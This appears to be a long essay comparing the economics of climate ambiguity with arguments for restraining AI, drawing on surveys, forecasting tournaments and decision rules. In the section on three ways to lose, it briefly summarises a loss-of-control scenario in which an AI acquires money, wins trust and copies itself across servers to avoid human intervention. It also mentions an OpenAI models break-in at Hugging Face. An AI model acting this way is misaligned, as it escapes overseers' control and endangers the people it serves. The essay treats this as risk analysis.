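With this function and a discount rate on wellbeing of 0.1 percent a year, the 560 ppm path is worth about 20 percent of consumption to an ambiguity-neutral policymaker and about 45 percent to one with $\xi = 10$. The ambiguity premium is therefore about 25 percentage points, compared with roughly 0.03 under standard damages. Ambiguity aversion now matters about as much as $\eta$, which climate economists have argued over for years.

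The jump occurs partly because the steep function turns disagreement about the chance of extreme warming into large differences in consumption, which become even larger differences in expected utility because an extra dollar matters most to poor people. The formula also contains the square of the spread across models, so a spread ten times as wide has a hundred times the effect, provided the spread is small enough for the formula to be reasonably accurate. As $\xi$ rises further, the value of the policy levels off because the worst models already have nearly all the weight.

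The climate precedent is therefore weak if climate harm rises smoothly and strong if it has something close to a threshold. This counts against the view that climate reasoning fails for AI because AI harm might be abrupt, since the climate argument is strongest when harm is nearly abrupt. A set of models in which some predict great prosperity and others extinction would have a wider spread than anything in DICE.

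A wide spread determines how much ambiguity aversion matters, but not which policy it favours. For AI, the favoured policy still depends on whether restraint helps most under the models that predict disaster.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a change in the climate system that later cooling would not undo, such as the release of methane from thawing permafrost. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds one to DICE. The threshold lies somewhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper limit of 4.27°C, and the policymaker considers every temperature in that range equally likely. The chance of crossing the threshold in a given year is that year's warming divided by the distance left to the limit. At 1°C above the preindustrial level, a further 0.03°C of warming has a 0.9 percent chance of crossing it. At 3°C, the chance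 rises to 2.4 percent for the same increase, because the policymaker has learned that the threshold lies in the narrower range that remains.

Depending on the run, crossing the threshold either raises climate sensitivity from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C or reduces the carbon dioxide that oceans and forests absorb by 25, 50 or 75 percent. Unlike Millner and colleagues, Lemoine and Traeger solve for the best policy, which they express as a tax on carbon dioxide.

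The possibility of tipping changes the best tax through two channels. An extra tonne of emissions makes a crossing more likely, and it also does a different amount of harm after a crossing than before one. Ambiguity aversion can strengthen or weaken either channel. The effect on the first is easiest to see. Let $V_0$ be the value of the future if the threshold holds, $V_1$ the lower value if it gives way, and $h$ the hazard. With a concave function $f$ for ambiguity aversion, the policymaker values the future at

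$$W = f^{-1}\big[(1-h)\,f(V_0) + h\,f(V_1)\big]$$

The benefit of a small reduction in the hazard is the rate at which $W$ falls as $h$ rises:

$$-\frac{dW}{dh} = \frac{f(V_0) - f(V_1)}{f'(W)}$$

A neutral policymaker values hazard reduction at a rate of $V_0 - V_1$, whatever the hazard. If $V_0$ is 4, $V_1$ is 1 and $f$ is the square root, that rate is 3, while the averse policymaker's rate is $2(2-h)$, where $h$ is the hazard. The averse policymaker's rate is 3.98 when the hazard is 1 percent, 3 when it is 50 percent, and 2.2 when it is 90 percent. When disaster is very likely, the averse policymaker would rather save resources for life after it than spend them on a slightly better chance of avoiding it.

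Ambiguity aversion would favour preventing an AI hazard of a few percent a year. It could have the opposite effect for someone who thought a particular step, such as deploying a certain system, was more likely than not to end in disaster, but only if there would be something worth saving for afterwards.

Annual hazards in the climate simulations are low, so ambiguity aversion raises the carbon tax, but not by much. The best tax in 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide with no tipping point, $13.50 with the strongest change in climate sensitivity, and $14 with the strongest weakening of carbon absorption. For tipping points of medium strength, extreme ambiguity aversion adds 6 percent to the tax in 2015. By 2050 it adds 12 percent if the tipping point raises climate sensitivity and 7 percent if it weakens absorption. Peak warming changes by less than 0.2°C over the whole range of attitudes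 to ambiguity that Lemoine and Traeger tried.

Beliefs about where the threshold lies matter more than ambiguity aversion. If the policymaker is sure that it lies below 3°C, the 2015 tax rises as high as $16.50 for the strong tipping points, even without ambiguity aversion. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), the published version of the work on ambiguity, again concludes that aversion raises the tax "only by a small amount".

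This seems to conflict with the large premium under Weitzman's damages, since a tipping point is a threshold. The premiums probably differ because of how much people lose by crossing the threshold. Lemoine and Traeger change the climate's behaviour but keep DICE's mild relation between temperature and output. Under that relation, raising climate sensitivity from 3°C to 6°C increases the eventual damage from doubled carbon dioxide from about 2.5 percent of output to about 9 percent. The change is abrupt, but its moderate cost produces only a moderate ambiguity premium. The AI disasters that people compare with climate tipping points would cost far more than 9 percent of output, which brings them closer to Weitzman's curve.

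Lemoine and Traeger also define ambiguity narrowly. Their policymaker has one distribution for the threshold and treats it with extra caution because it is a guess. They represent experts with rival distributions only through separate runs that move the upper limit. The small premium is therefore evidence about distrust of a single estimate, and weaker evidence about disagreement like that among the twenty climate sensitivity studies or among people who forecast AI risk.

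### Learning and changing course

Millner and colleagues compare fixed emission paths, so business as usual continues on schedule however hot the planet becomes. They fixed the paths because a model that tracked learning about all twenty distributions would need 59 extra variables, too many to solve. Instead, they tested two extremes, with the ambiguity either disappearing after thirty years or lasting forever, and argued that any realistic pace of learning would fall between them. The two extremes give almost identical results with DICE's damage function. But policy does not respond to new knowledge in either case, and being able to change policy is much of the reason for wanting that knowledge.

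In *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, a preliminary draft, Jensen and Traeger model a policymaker who each year observes the temperature, revises a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, and chooses emissions again. Random variation in the weather slows the learning. They find that moderately large ambiguity aversion adds a "very small" premium to the best carbon tax. The premium is more noticeable when there is far more carbon dioxide in the air than the best policy would allow, but even then it does not dominate.

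Being able to change policy later raises expected utility most under the pessimistic models. If the climate proves very sensitive, a government that notices can cut emissions more, so the expected utility of today's policy under that model is higher than it would be on a fixed path. This narrows the gap in expected utility between the models, and because the penalty for ambiguity is roughly proportional to the square of that gap, halving the gap removes about three quarters of the penalty. Jensen and Traeger argue that earlier estimates of a large premium come more from the assumed degree of ambiguity aversion, and sometimes from fixed policies, than from ambiguity itself. They point out, for example, that Barnett and colleagues found an economically significant premium in 2020 with learning switched off.

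Jensen and Traeger's draft does not settle the question, because it differs from the study by Millner and colleagues in more than learning. It uses DICE's functional forms, and Millner and colleagues had found little effect with DICE's standard damages even on a fixed path. Jensen and Traeger also assume that climate sensitivity is normally distributed with a mean and a variance of 3, which makes the learning easier to calculate. This distribution implies about a 4 percent chance of a value above 6°C and only a 0.2 percent chance of one above 8°C. They acknowledge that most estimates have a fatter upper tail, which is where ambiguity about the climate does the most harm.

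For AI, the size of the premium would depend on whether anyone could correct a mistake. If developers and governments could see danger growing and tighten their controls in time, Jensen and Traeger's small premium would be the better guide. An abrupt and irreversible loss of control would leave no chance to respond afterwards, so the fixed-path results would be more relevant. Real governments also don't revise emissions optimally every year, as the modelled policymaker does, and the more slowly they respond to evidence, the less learning reduces the premium.

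### Ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions

None of the simulations discussed so far treats the cost of abatement as ambiguous. Heal and Millner argue that a climate-economy model should try to represent all our uncertainty about both costs and benefits. Recent work by Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang partly does this. They used the smooth ambiguity model to introduce ambiguity about climate sensitivity, damages and abatement cost separately, according to *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary by the journal's publisher, KeAi.

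| What the policymaker is averse to ambiguity about | Best cut in emissions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.49% | |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.93% | +5.44 points |
| Economic damage | 54.11% | +2.62 points |
| Cost of abatement | 48.79% | −2.70 points |

Ambiguity about cost lowers abatement because larger emissions cuts expose the policymaker to more of that ambiguity. In this calibration, the effects of ambiguity about damage and about cost almost exactly cancel. The net effect would still favour abatement because of ambiguity about climate sensitivity, but only if the effects are roughly additive. They may not be, since the paper also finds that two sources of ambiguity can reinforce or offset each other, depending on how the policymaker thinks they are related.

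Millner and colleagues expected ambiguity about abatement costs to matter far less than ambiguity about damages, and wrote that they would be surprised if including it changed the direction of their results. The figures from Liu and co-authors do not contradict them on direction, but they do on size. This may be because Millner and colleagues were thinking of a world with a climate sensitivity above 6°C, while the newer model includes almost no catastrophic damage. Under that model's best policy without ambiguity, abatement costs 0.80 percent of output and climate damage costs 1.46 percent. When the two are that close, there is little reason to expect ambiguity about one to matter far more than ambiguity about the other.

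Liu and co-authors also find that the best emissions cut can shrink sharply, or vanish, even for an ambiguity-averse policymaker who strongly believes that others have overstated climate change or its damage.

The argument that catastrophe makes cost ambiguity unimportant gives supporters of AI restraint some support, because the losses they fear are larger than any in these models. But the cost of restraint could also be very large. If both the harm and the cost might be enormous, the calculation looks more like the Liu model, with its two nearly equal and opposite effects, than like the climate argument as Millner and colleagues framed it.

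### If the sceptic is right

Worst-case reasoning is easier to accept if acting on it costs little when the worst case turns out to be imaginary. In *Climate Economics for the Age of President Trump*, a set of slides for a Paris symposium, Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017) tested this by adding a climate "denier" model, in which emissions have no effect on temperature. They asked how a policymaker who is unsure whether to believe scientists or deniers should decide on a carbon tax. The payoffs below are percentages of 2015 world GDP, measured relative to the worst of the four outcomes.

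| | Tax carbon | Don't tax carbon |
|---|---|---|
| The scientists are right | 17 | 0 |
| The deniers are right | 34 | 41 |

Maxmin favours the tax, since its worst outcome is 17 and the worst outcome without it is 0. Minimax regret also favours the tax. This rule measures how far each choice falls short of what would have been best in hindsight, and picks the choice whose largest shortfall is smallest. The shortfall is 17 for not taxing carbon when the scientists are right, and 7 for taxing it when the deniers are right. Expected utility favours the tax unless the probability that the deniers are right exceeds 17/24, or about 70 percent.

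So all three rules agree for anyone who is not already fairly sure that the deniers are right, and they agree because the tax is cheap. Call the loss from inaction when the danger is real $B$, and the loss from needless action $C$. Expected utility favours acting as long as the probability that the danger is imaginary is below

$$\frac{B}{B + C}$$

With $B$ at 17 and $C$ at 7, the cut-off is 70 percent. It would fall to 50 percent if needless action cost as much as neglect, and to 25 percent if it cost three times as much. Under minimax regret, the tax would stop being worthwhile once $C$ passed 17. Under maxmin, it would remain worthwhile until $C$ reached 41, when taxing carbon in the deniers' world would leave people as poor as ignoring a real danger would. Maxmin would therefore justify a precaution nearly six times as expensive as the actual one, and most people who accept maxmin on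 climate have never had to consider paying that much.

A larger exercise on the same slides combines the denier model with the climate components of DICE and two other integrated assessment models, PAGE and FUND. Rezai and van der Ploeg find the best policy for each model, then test how well it performs if another model is right. Maxmin selects the DICE policy, with an initial carbon price of $76 per tonne of carbon. Under minimax regret, including the denier model lowers the initial price from $51 (the FUND policy) to $47 (the PAGE policy).

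Ambiguity aversion has a modest effect on these results unless it is extreme. If the policymaker gives the deniers a 61 percent chance of being right, peak warming under the best policy is 4.5°C without ambiguity aversion and 4.3°C with an ambiguity aversion coefficient of 60, which the slides describe as typical of estimates in macroeconomics. The effect is large only when the coefficient is in the high hundreds. At 800, a policymaker who starts with even odds acts as if the deniers had only a 20 percent chance of being right.

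An equivalent calculation for AI would need a figure for $C$, the world's loss from restraining AI that was safe all along. Someone who expects AI to add a few percent to output might put $C$ near the cost of a carbon tax, while someone who expects AI to transform the economy would put $C$ far higher and find the same worst-case reasoning much harder to accept.

### How little the damage functions rest on

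The size of the ambiguity premium depends heavily on the damage assumed at high temperatures, the part of the climate models with the least evidence. Economists usually estimate the loss at about 2.5°C of warming, choose a formula that passes through that point, and extend it to higher temperatures. Millner and colleagues describe the choice of formula as "essentially unsupported by data of any sort". Warming of 5°C would exceed the difference between today's temperature and that of the last ice age, so humans have no experience from which to estimate its effect on a modern economy.

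Rezai and van der Ploeg use a third damage function in their four-model exercise. The table gives the percentage of output lost under each function. The figures for DICE and for Rezai and van der Ploeg come from their formulas.

| Warming | DICE | Rezai and van der Ploeg | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 3.5°C | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 4°C | 4.3 | 5.6 | 9 |
| 5°C | 6.5 | 12 | 25 |
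| 10°C | 22 | 84 | over 95 |

The three damage functions give practically the same losses at 2.5°C of warming. At 5°C the highest estimate is nearly four times the lowest, and at 10°C one function puts the loss at about a fifth of the economy and another at almost all of it. We cannot determine which is right from existing data, because the world has warmed by much less than 2.5°C.

Millner and colleagues treat climate sensitivity as ambiguous because scientists have published probability distributions for it. Nobody has credible distributions for damage at 5°C, so they run the analysis with each of two damage functions in turn, treating it as certain. They note the irony that formal tools can credibly represent only the least ambiguous part of the problem. The premium is negligible with one damage function and very large with the other, and choosing between them requires a judgement about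 damages, on which the twenty distributions for climate sensitivity provide no evidence.

This weakens the contrast between climate science, which has physical models, and AI, where there is no agreed mechanism of catastrophe. The climate argument also needs a model of how much harm warming would do, and economists have no evidence for their formulas at the temperatures that matter most to the argument. Anyone who accepts ambiguity aversion as a strong reason for cutting emissions is relying on such a formula, and cannot consistently reject the AI argument just because its estimates of harm are speculative.

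## Expert judgement: one disputed parameter or no shared model

The models behind the climate argument produce different probability distributions for the same quantity, climate sensitivity. The nearest equivalent for AI is a collection of surveys and forecasts, in which two people can give the same probability of catastrophe but mean quite different catastrophes.

### The range for climate sensitivity

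The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its current estimates of climate sensitivity in 2021. Its best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range (at least two-thirds probability) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range (at least 90 percent) of 2 to 5°C. In 2013 its likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and it gave no best estimate because different kinds of evidence gave different values.

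Scientists who disagree about climate sensitivity still share an equation:

$$S = \frac{F}{\lambda}$$

Here $S$ is climate sensitivity and $F$ is the extra energy that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, about 3.9 watts per square metre. The feedback parameter $\lambda$ is the extra energy the planet sends back to space for each degree it warms. If $\lambda$ is 1.3, $S$ is 3°C, and halving $\lambda$ doubles $S$ to 6°C. Most of the dispute is about how clouds affect $\lambda$. The equation also helps to explain the long upper tail in the published distributions, because a small error in $\lambda$ changes $S$ most when $\lambda$ is small.

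To reach its range, the IPCC combined four kinds of evidence: studies of processes such as cloud formation, the temperature record since the nineteenth century, traces of ancient climates, and statistical relations between the sensitivity of climate models and things scientists can observe today. It judged these independent enough that together they supported a narrower range.

That judgement casts doubt on premise 2 of the climate argument, which relies on Heal and Millner's view that nobody can disentangle what the estimates have in common. A policymaker who accepts the IPCC's synthesis faces less ambiguity, because they have one rough distribution instead of twenty rival ones. Some ambiguity remains because the IPCC is less confident about the upper limit of 5°C than about the lower limit of 2°C, and the case for cutting emissions depends most on the upper end.

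### What AI researchers and forecasters were asked

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the method. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. These respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

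In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-range questions) tried to persuade each other. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports that the participants disagreed more about AI than about nuclear, biological or climate risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a late-2025 Delphi study, in which a further 272 experts answered the same questions about 24 risks over several rounds.

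| Exercise | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 32 AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 89 superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%, middle half about 0% to 1% |
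| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 AI experts | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

The events in the table are very different. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so we can learn almost nothing about extinction from the Delphi figures. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 about another event, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population.

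Even people who answer the same question disagree widely. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of its extinction question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces results from a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, in which the lowest quarter of researchers gave 1 percent or less. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

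Small changes in wording also matter. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer to the general question was 5 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 10 percent for a narrower version, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the narrower event cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody need have contradicted themselves, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a twofold difference between groups of this size. It seems more likely that many respondents have no stable probability in mind and form one partly in response to the question. By 2024 the median for the general question had also reached 10 percent. That might reflect growing alarm, but the change is no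 larger than the effect of wording.

People who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply to the survey, and its authors think the sample under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used. A separate study, which Portfolio also describes, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3 percent named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation. Quoting only one of them would give a misleading picture of the profession.

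Most of these exercises asked only how likely a catastrophe is, which is their most serious gap for a decision under ambiguity. Both maxmin and the smooth model require the probability of catastrophe with the precaution and without it. An estimate of climate sensitivity can be entered into DICE, but no comparable model exists for a researcher's estimate of a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe. It is also unclear what policy the researcher assumed. Some people may give a low figure because they expect governments to intervene.

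The Delphi study comes closer, because its experts rated each risk twice, once for business as usual and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations". The number of risks above the 10 percent line fell from 18 under business as usual to five with mitigations, so the experts evidently expect precautions to help. But premise 3 requires precautions to help most under the most pessimistic models, and we can't tell from these counts whether the most worried experts expected the largest improvement.

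### Three ways to lose

AI experts disagree about causes as well as probabilities. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, call their article a "consensus paper" but acknowledge a lack of consensus about how exactly extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the proposed causes into misalignment, misuse and systemic risks.

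Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train systems with a reward signal that captures only part of what they want, and the training data cannot cover every situation the system will meet. A capable system might therefore pursue the wrong goal in new circumstances. Bengio and colleagues describe how such a system could acquire money, win people's trust and copy itself across servers to avoid human intervention, resulting in a loss of control.

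Misuse requires no such failure, because the system does what its user wants. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argues that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, but that AI could give the skills to those who want to use one (relayed in *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025).

Humans could also lose their influence gradually. If AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply than people do, companies, governments and armies that insist on human checks may fall behind their rivals. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI systems would not need to plot for influence if people freely handed it over. Grey and Segerie list this as a systemic risk, along with the concentration of power, and stress that such harm can occur without any single AI system behaving badly.

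| | What its probability depends on |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether training produces the intended goals, and whether people can detect and stop a system that has others |
| Misuse | How many people want to cause mass harm, how much AI adds to their abilities, and how good the defences are |
| Gradual loss of influence | How strongly competition rewards handing over decisions, and whether institutions can take them back |

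Estimates of AI risk share no parameter comparable to $\lambda$. Better measurements of clouds would change every estimate of climate sensitivity, but evidence about one cause of AI catastrophe may have no bearing on the others. If researchers learned to build systems that always do what their users intend, loss of control would become much less likely, but terrorists would have a more dependable tool and companies would have more reason to hand over decisions to AI.

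More than one of these causes could operate at once, whereas only one value of climate sensitivity can be correct. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of over 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit into any single category. A complete model of AI risk would need a probability for each cause and an account of how they interact. Two researchers could agree on a total risk of 10 percent while one attributes nearly all of it to misalignment and the other to misuse.

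They might well disagree about restraint too. Allowing only a few licensed developers to build advanced AI could make misuse harder but would also concentrate power. A survey median does not show this disagreement, which may matter more for policy than the difference between 5 and 10 percent. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 46 percent of researchers thought that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. About 70 percent said the same of dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses.

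### Who chooses the models

Physics rules out most values of climate sensitivity, so two economists who assemble model sets independently will produce similar ones. It is hard to decide whether to include the denier model because it comes from outside the science. For AI, that decision is hard for nearly every model, because no theory determines which models belong in the set. Under maxmin, the choice of which models to include can determine the answer.

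An invented example makes the problem concrete. A catastrophe costs 100 and restraint costs 5. The figures are expected utilities.

| Model | Proceed | Restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI remains a modest, safe technology | 0 | −5 |
| 2. AI may escape control; restraint cuts the risk from 20% to 5% | −20 | −10 |
| 3. AI would help prevent some other catastrophe; restraint raises the risk from 10% to 30% | −10 | −35 |
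| 4. AI will almost certainly escape control; restraint cuts the risk from 95% to 40% | −95 | −45 |

People defend versions of models 3 and 4. Mandel warns that a civilisation that applies the precautionary principle too strictly might block the technology it needs to avoid extinction, as in model 3. Model 4 resembles the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book that everyone dies if developers build superhuman AI with present methods.

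With only the first two models in the set, maxmin recommends restraint, because the worst result of restraint is −10 and the worst result of proceeding is −20. Adding model 3 makes −35 the worst result of restraint, so maxmin recommends proceeding. Adding model 4 switches the recommendation back to restraint. These changes come only from someone deciding which models are serious enough to include, without learning anything new.

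Expected utility is less sensitive here too. If the first two models share the remaining weight equally, adding model 3 reverses the decision only if its weight exceeds one eleventh. But the analyst must then justify the weights. An analyst who weights models of AI risk equally, as Millner and colleagues did with their climate distributions, has to decide what counts as one model. If there is one model of loss of control and one of misuse, each gets half the weight. Splitting loss of control into three scenarios, each counted as a model, raises its share to three quarters, although the evidence is the same.

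The models may also differ in which events they include as possible. Carpenter and colleagues argue that for advanced AI nobody can list all the relevant events, which they regard as a deeper problem than not knowing the probabilities of listed events. They contrast this with climate science, where researchers agree on what to measure, such as temperature and sea level.

Ambiguity models are still usable. Two models can describe different events, provided that someone can value all the events on one scale. This is hard because it requires judging how bad permanent disempowerment is compared with extinction, and AI Impacts' question puts the two in a single category. Events that nobody has imagined are a harder problem, because no one can say whether restraint makes them more or less likely. An analyst can add a line for "anything else" to every model, but will have no basis for the numbers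 on it.

### Three routes to a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reject the estimates altogether in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom based on a probability must be able to explain where the probability came from. They find only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

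The inductive route estimates a probability from how often similar events have happened, as an insurer does when setting a driver's premium. Proposed comparisons for AI include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that the lack of a good comparison is a matter of degree. Newer events, such as the break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, may be closer comparisons, though they still fall far short of extinction.

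A deductive estimate comes from a theory of how the event happens. This works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. For AI, the closest attempts estimate when a system might match the computing power of the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much weaker than those about asteroids, and in any case the result would not show whether humans could keep control.

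That leaves subjective estimates, in which the forecaster asks people to trust a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the 2022 tournament, where the high end of the AI experts' estimates was at least a hundred times the low end of the superforecasters'. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Their written explanations contained speculation about what AI might do but no quantitative models of it.

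Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scores cannot be used to identify someone who exaggerates rare risks, though a good record on other questions might justify some trust. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two differ slightly on one question in a hundred, so the better forecaster's lead is tiny compared with the luck in both scores. They calculate that identifying the better forecaster with 95 percent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

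These figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, their luck largely cancels out, and about a hundred thousand questions are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand are enough. A test designed for the purpose could therefore, in principle, detect exaggeration of rare risks. It could not show that skill with other rare events carries over to extinction from AI, so this part of the argument depends mostly on the lack of comparable events.

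Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons to expect underestimates too, but leave these aside because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Placing the burden there is a principle about the use of state power, and a reader who rejects it will find the case for bias one-sided.

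### The reply from ambiguity

An advocate of precaution can accept nearly all of this. Ellsberg's urn was about unreliable probabilities, and economists developed maxmin and the smooth model for people who cannot defend a single number. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, takes roughly this position. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he said in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate".

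The reply works against anyone who infers from the lack of a reliable probability that we may treat the risk as zero, but it does not remove the demand for justification. The person facing Ellsberg's urn cannot assign a single probability to black but can fully defend the model set, because everyone knows that sixty balls are black or yellow. An advocate of AI precaution has to say what replaces that knowledge.

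The published forecasts are one candidate. Let a catastrophe cost $L$, and suppose a precaution costs $c$ and removes a share $s$ of the risk under every model. If $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability in the set, maxmin recommends the precaution when

$$c < s \, p_{\max} \, L$$

If $L$ is 100, $c$ is 1 and $s$ is one half, the precaution is worthwhile when the highest probability is above 2 percent. The AI experts' median of 3 percent is above that threshold and the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is below it, so the decision depends on whether the set includes the AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would exclude them because they think forecasters trained to combine information and avoid bias tend to do better than specialists. The maxmin rule cannot settle that dispute, and its result depends only on the highest estimate, which they would trust least. The surveys also do not provide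 a value for $s$.

Under complete ignorance, the set would have to admit every possibility, including the hopeless model, and maxmin would no longer favour precaution. The argument therefore needs a set that includes serious danger but excludes hopelessness, and someone has to justify both limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal has a similar weakness. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on the essay asks whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Requiring a benefit when the risk is negligible means that a policy can be rejected on the most optimistic model alone, much as maxmin can reject one on the most pessimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk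 of extinction. They promise to argue for this later, and the claim needs as much support as the forecasts they criticise.

### Scenarios priced by underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to build a list of outcomes and attach numbers to them. They base it on an exercise that the United States government requires of insurers under its terrorism insurance programme. In one version, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the description is specific enough for an insurer to work out which of its insured buildings and workers would be affected.

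For AI, an agency would write a detailed account of a catastrophe. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, experienced in pricing disasters, would estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the loss if it occurred. They would revise their estimates as real events occurred. The agency would publish the combined estimate and write the next scenario.

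In the simplest mathematical model, disasters occur at random at a constant average rate, and the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many disasters occur. The expected annual loss is then the average number of disasters a year multiplied by the average loss per disaster. A disaster with a 2 percent annual chance and an average loss of $50 billion adds $1 billion to the expected annual loss. Carpenter and colleagues divide all possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those known only to God. Each round of scenario writing moves some disasters from the third category to the second, which Carpenter and colleagues argue produces better estimates than relying on past events alone.

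Scenarios of this kind could also provide what premise 3 requires and the surveys lack, an estimate of a precaution's effect. Carpenter and colleagues want scenarios in which a different action at some earlier point would have prevented the loss. An underwriter who prices such a scenario with and without that action has estimated the action's effect.

But the underwriters' probabilities are still subjective. Insurers can estimate the cost of contaminated buildings because they have priced buildings for centuries, but that experience does little to help them estimate the chance that an AI system escapes control. Detail can also mislead, because psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot eliminate deep ambiguity. The method is also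 better suited to a subway attack than to gradual loss of influence, which has no single date, location or loss for an underwriter to price.

The procedure could still make a set of models easier to defend. If several groups of underwriters independently priced the same scenarios, with and without the same restrictions, their estimates would at least concern the same events and policies, just as the published distributions for climate sensitivity concern the same quantity. Critics could dispute the choice of scenarios, but they could see which ones the agency had left out and propose their own.

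## The observed record: accumulating warming and AI incidents

Climate scientists have been able to check their forecasts against observations for decades. They measure carbon dioxide in the air and the planet's temperature, and they know roughly how warming depends on carbon dioxide. The list of AI incidents is growing, but nobody has found a measurable quantity that rises in a known way as a catastrophe approaches.

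### A stock that scientists can measure

Carbon dioxide in the air averaged 426.8 ppm in 2025, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) measurements reported in CBS News' *Greenhouse gas levels set records in 2025, U.N. says, expressing alarm*. That is 53 percent above the level before 1750. About half of the carbon dioxide people emit each year stays in the air, while land and oceans absorb the rest.

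The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere changes little in one year and is easy to predict. It rose by 2.8 ppm between 2024 and 2025, about 2 percent of the increase people have caused since 1750. Betts, Jones and colleagues, in *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, expect an average of 429.4 ± 0.6 ppm at the Hawaiian observatory in 2026.

Temperature follows the same accumulated total. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that by 2025 people had warmed the planet by 1.37°C since the late nineteenth century, and that this figure is growing by 0.27°C a decade. The warming that carbon dioxide causes is close to proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. For a further amount $E$, in billions of tonnes, the central estimate is

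$$\Delta T \approx 0.45^\circ\text{C} \times \frac{E}{1000}$$

Emissions in 2025 were about 42 billion tonnes, which adds roughly 0.02°C.

Warming lags behind emissions because the oceans heat up slowly. The planet still absorbs more energy than it sends back to space, and this imbalance has more than doubled since 1976–1995. If emissions stopped, the oceans would keep warming for a while but would also keep absorbing carbon dioxide. The IPCC expects these two effects to roughly cancel, so temperatures would stay near their peak for decades.

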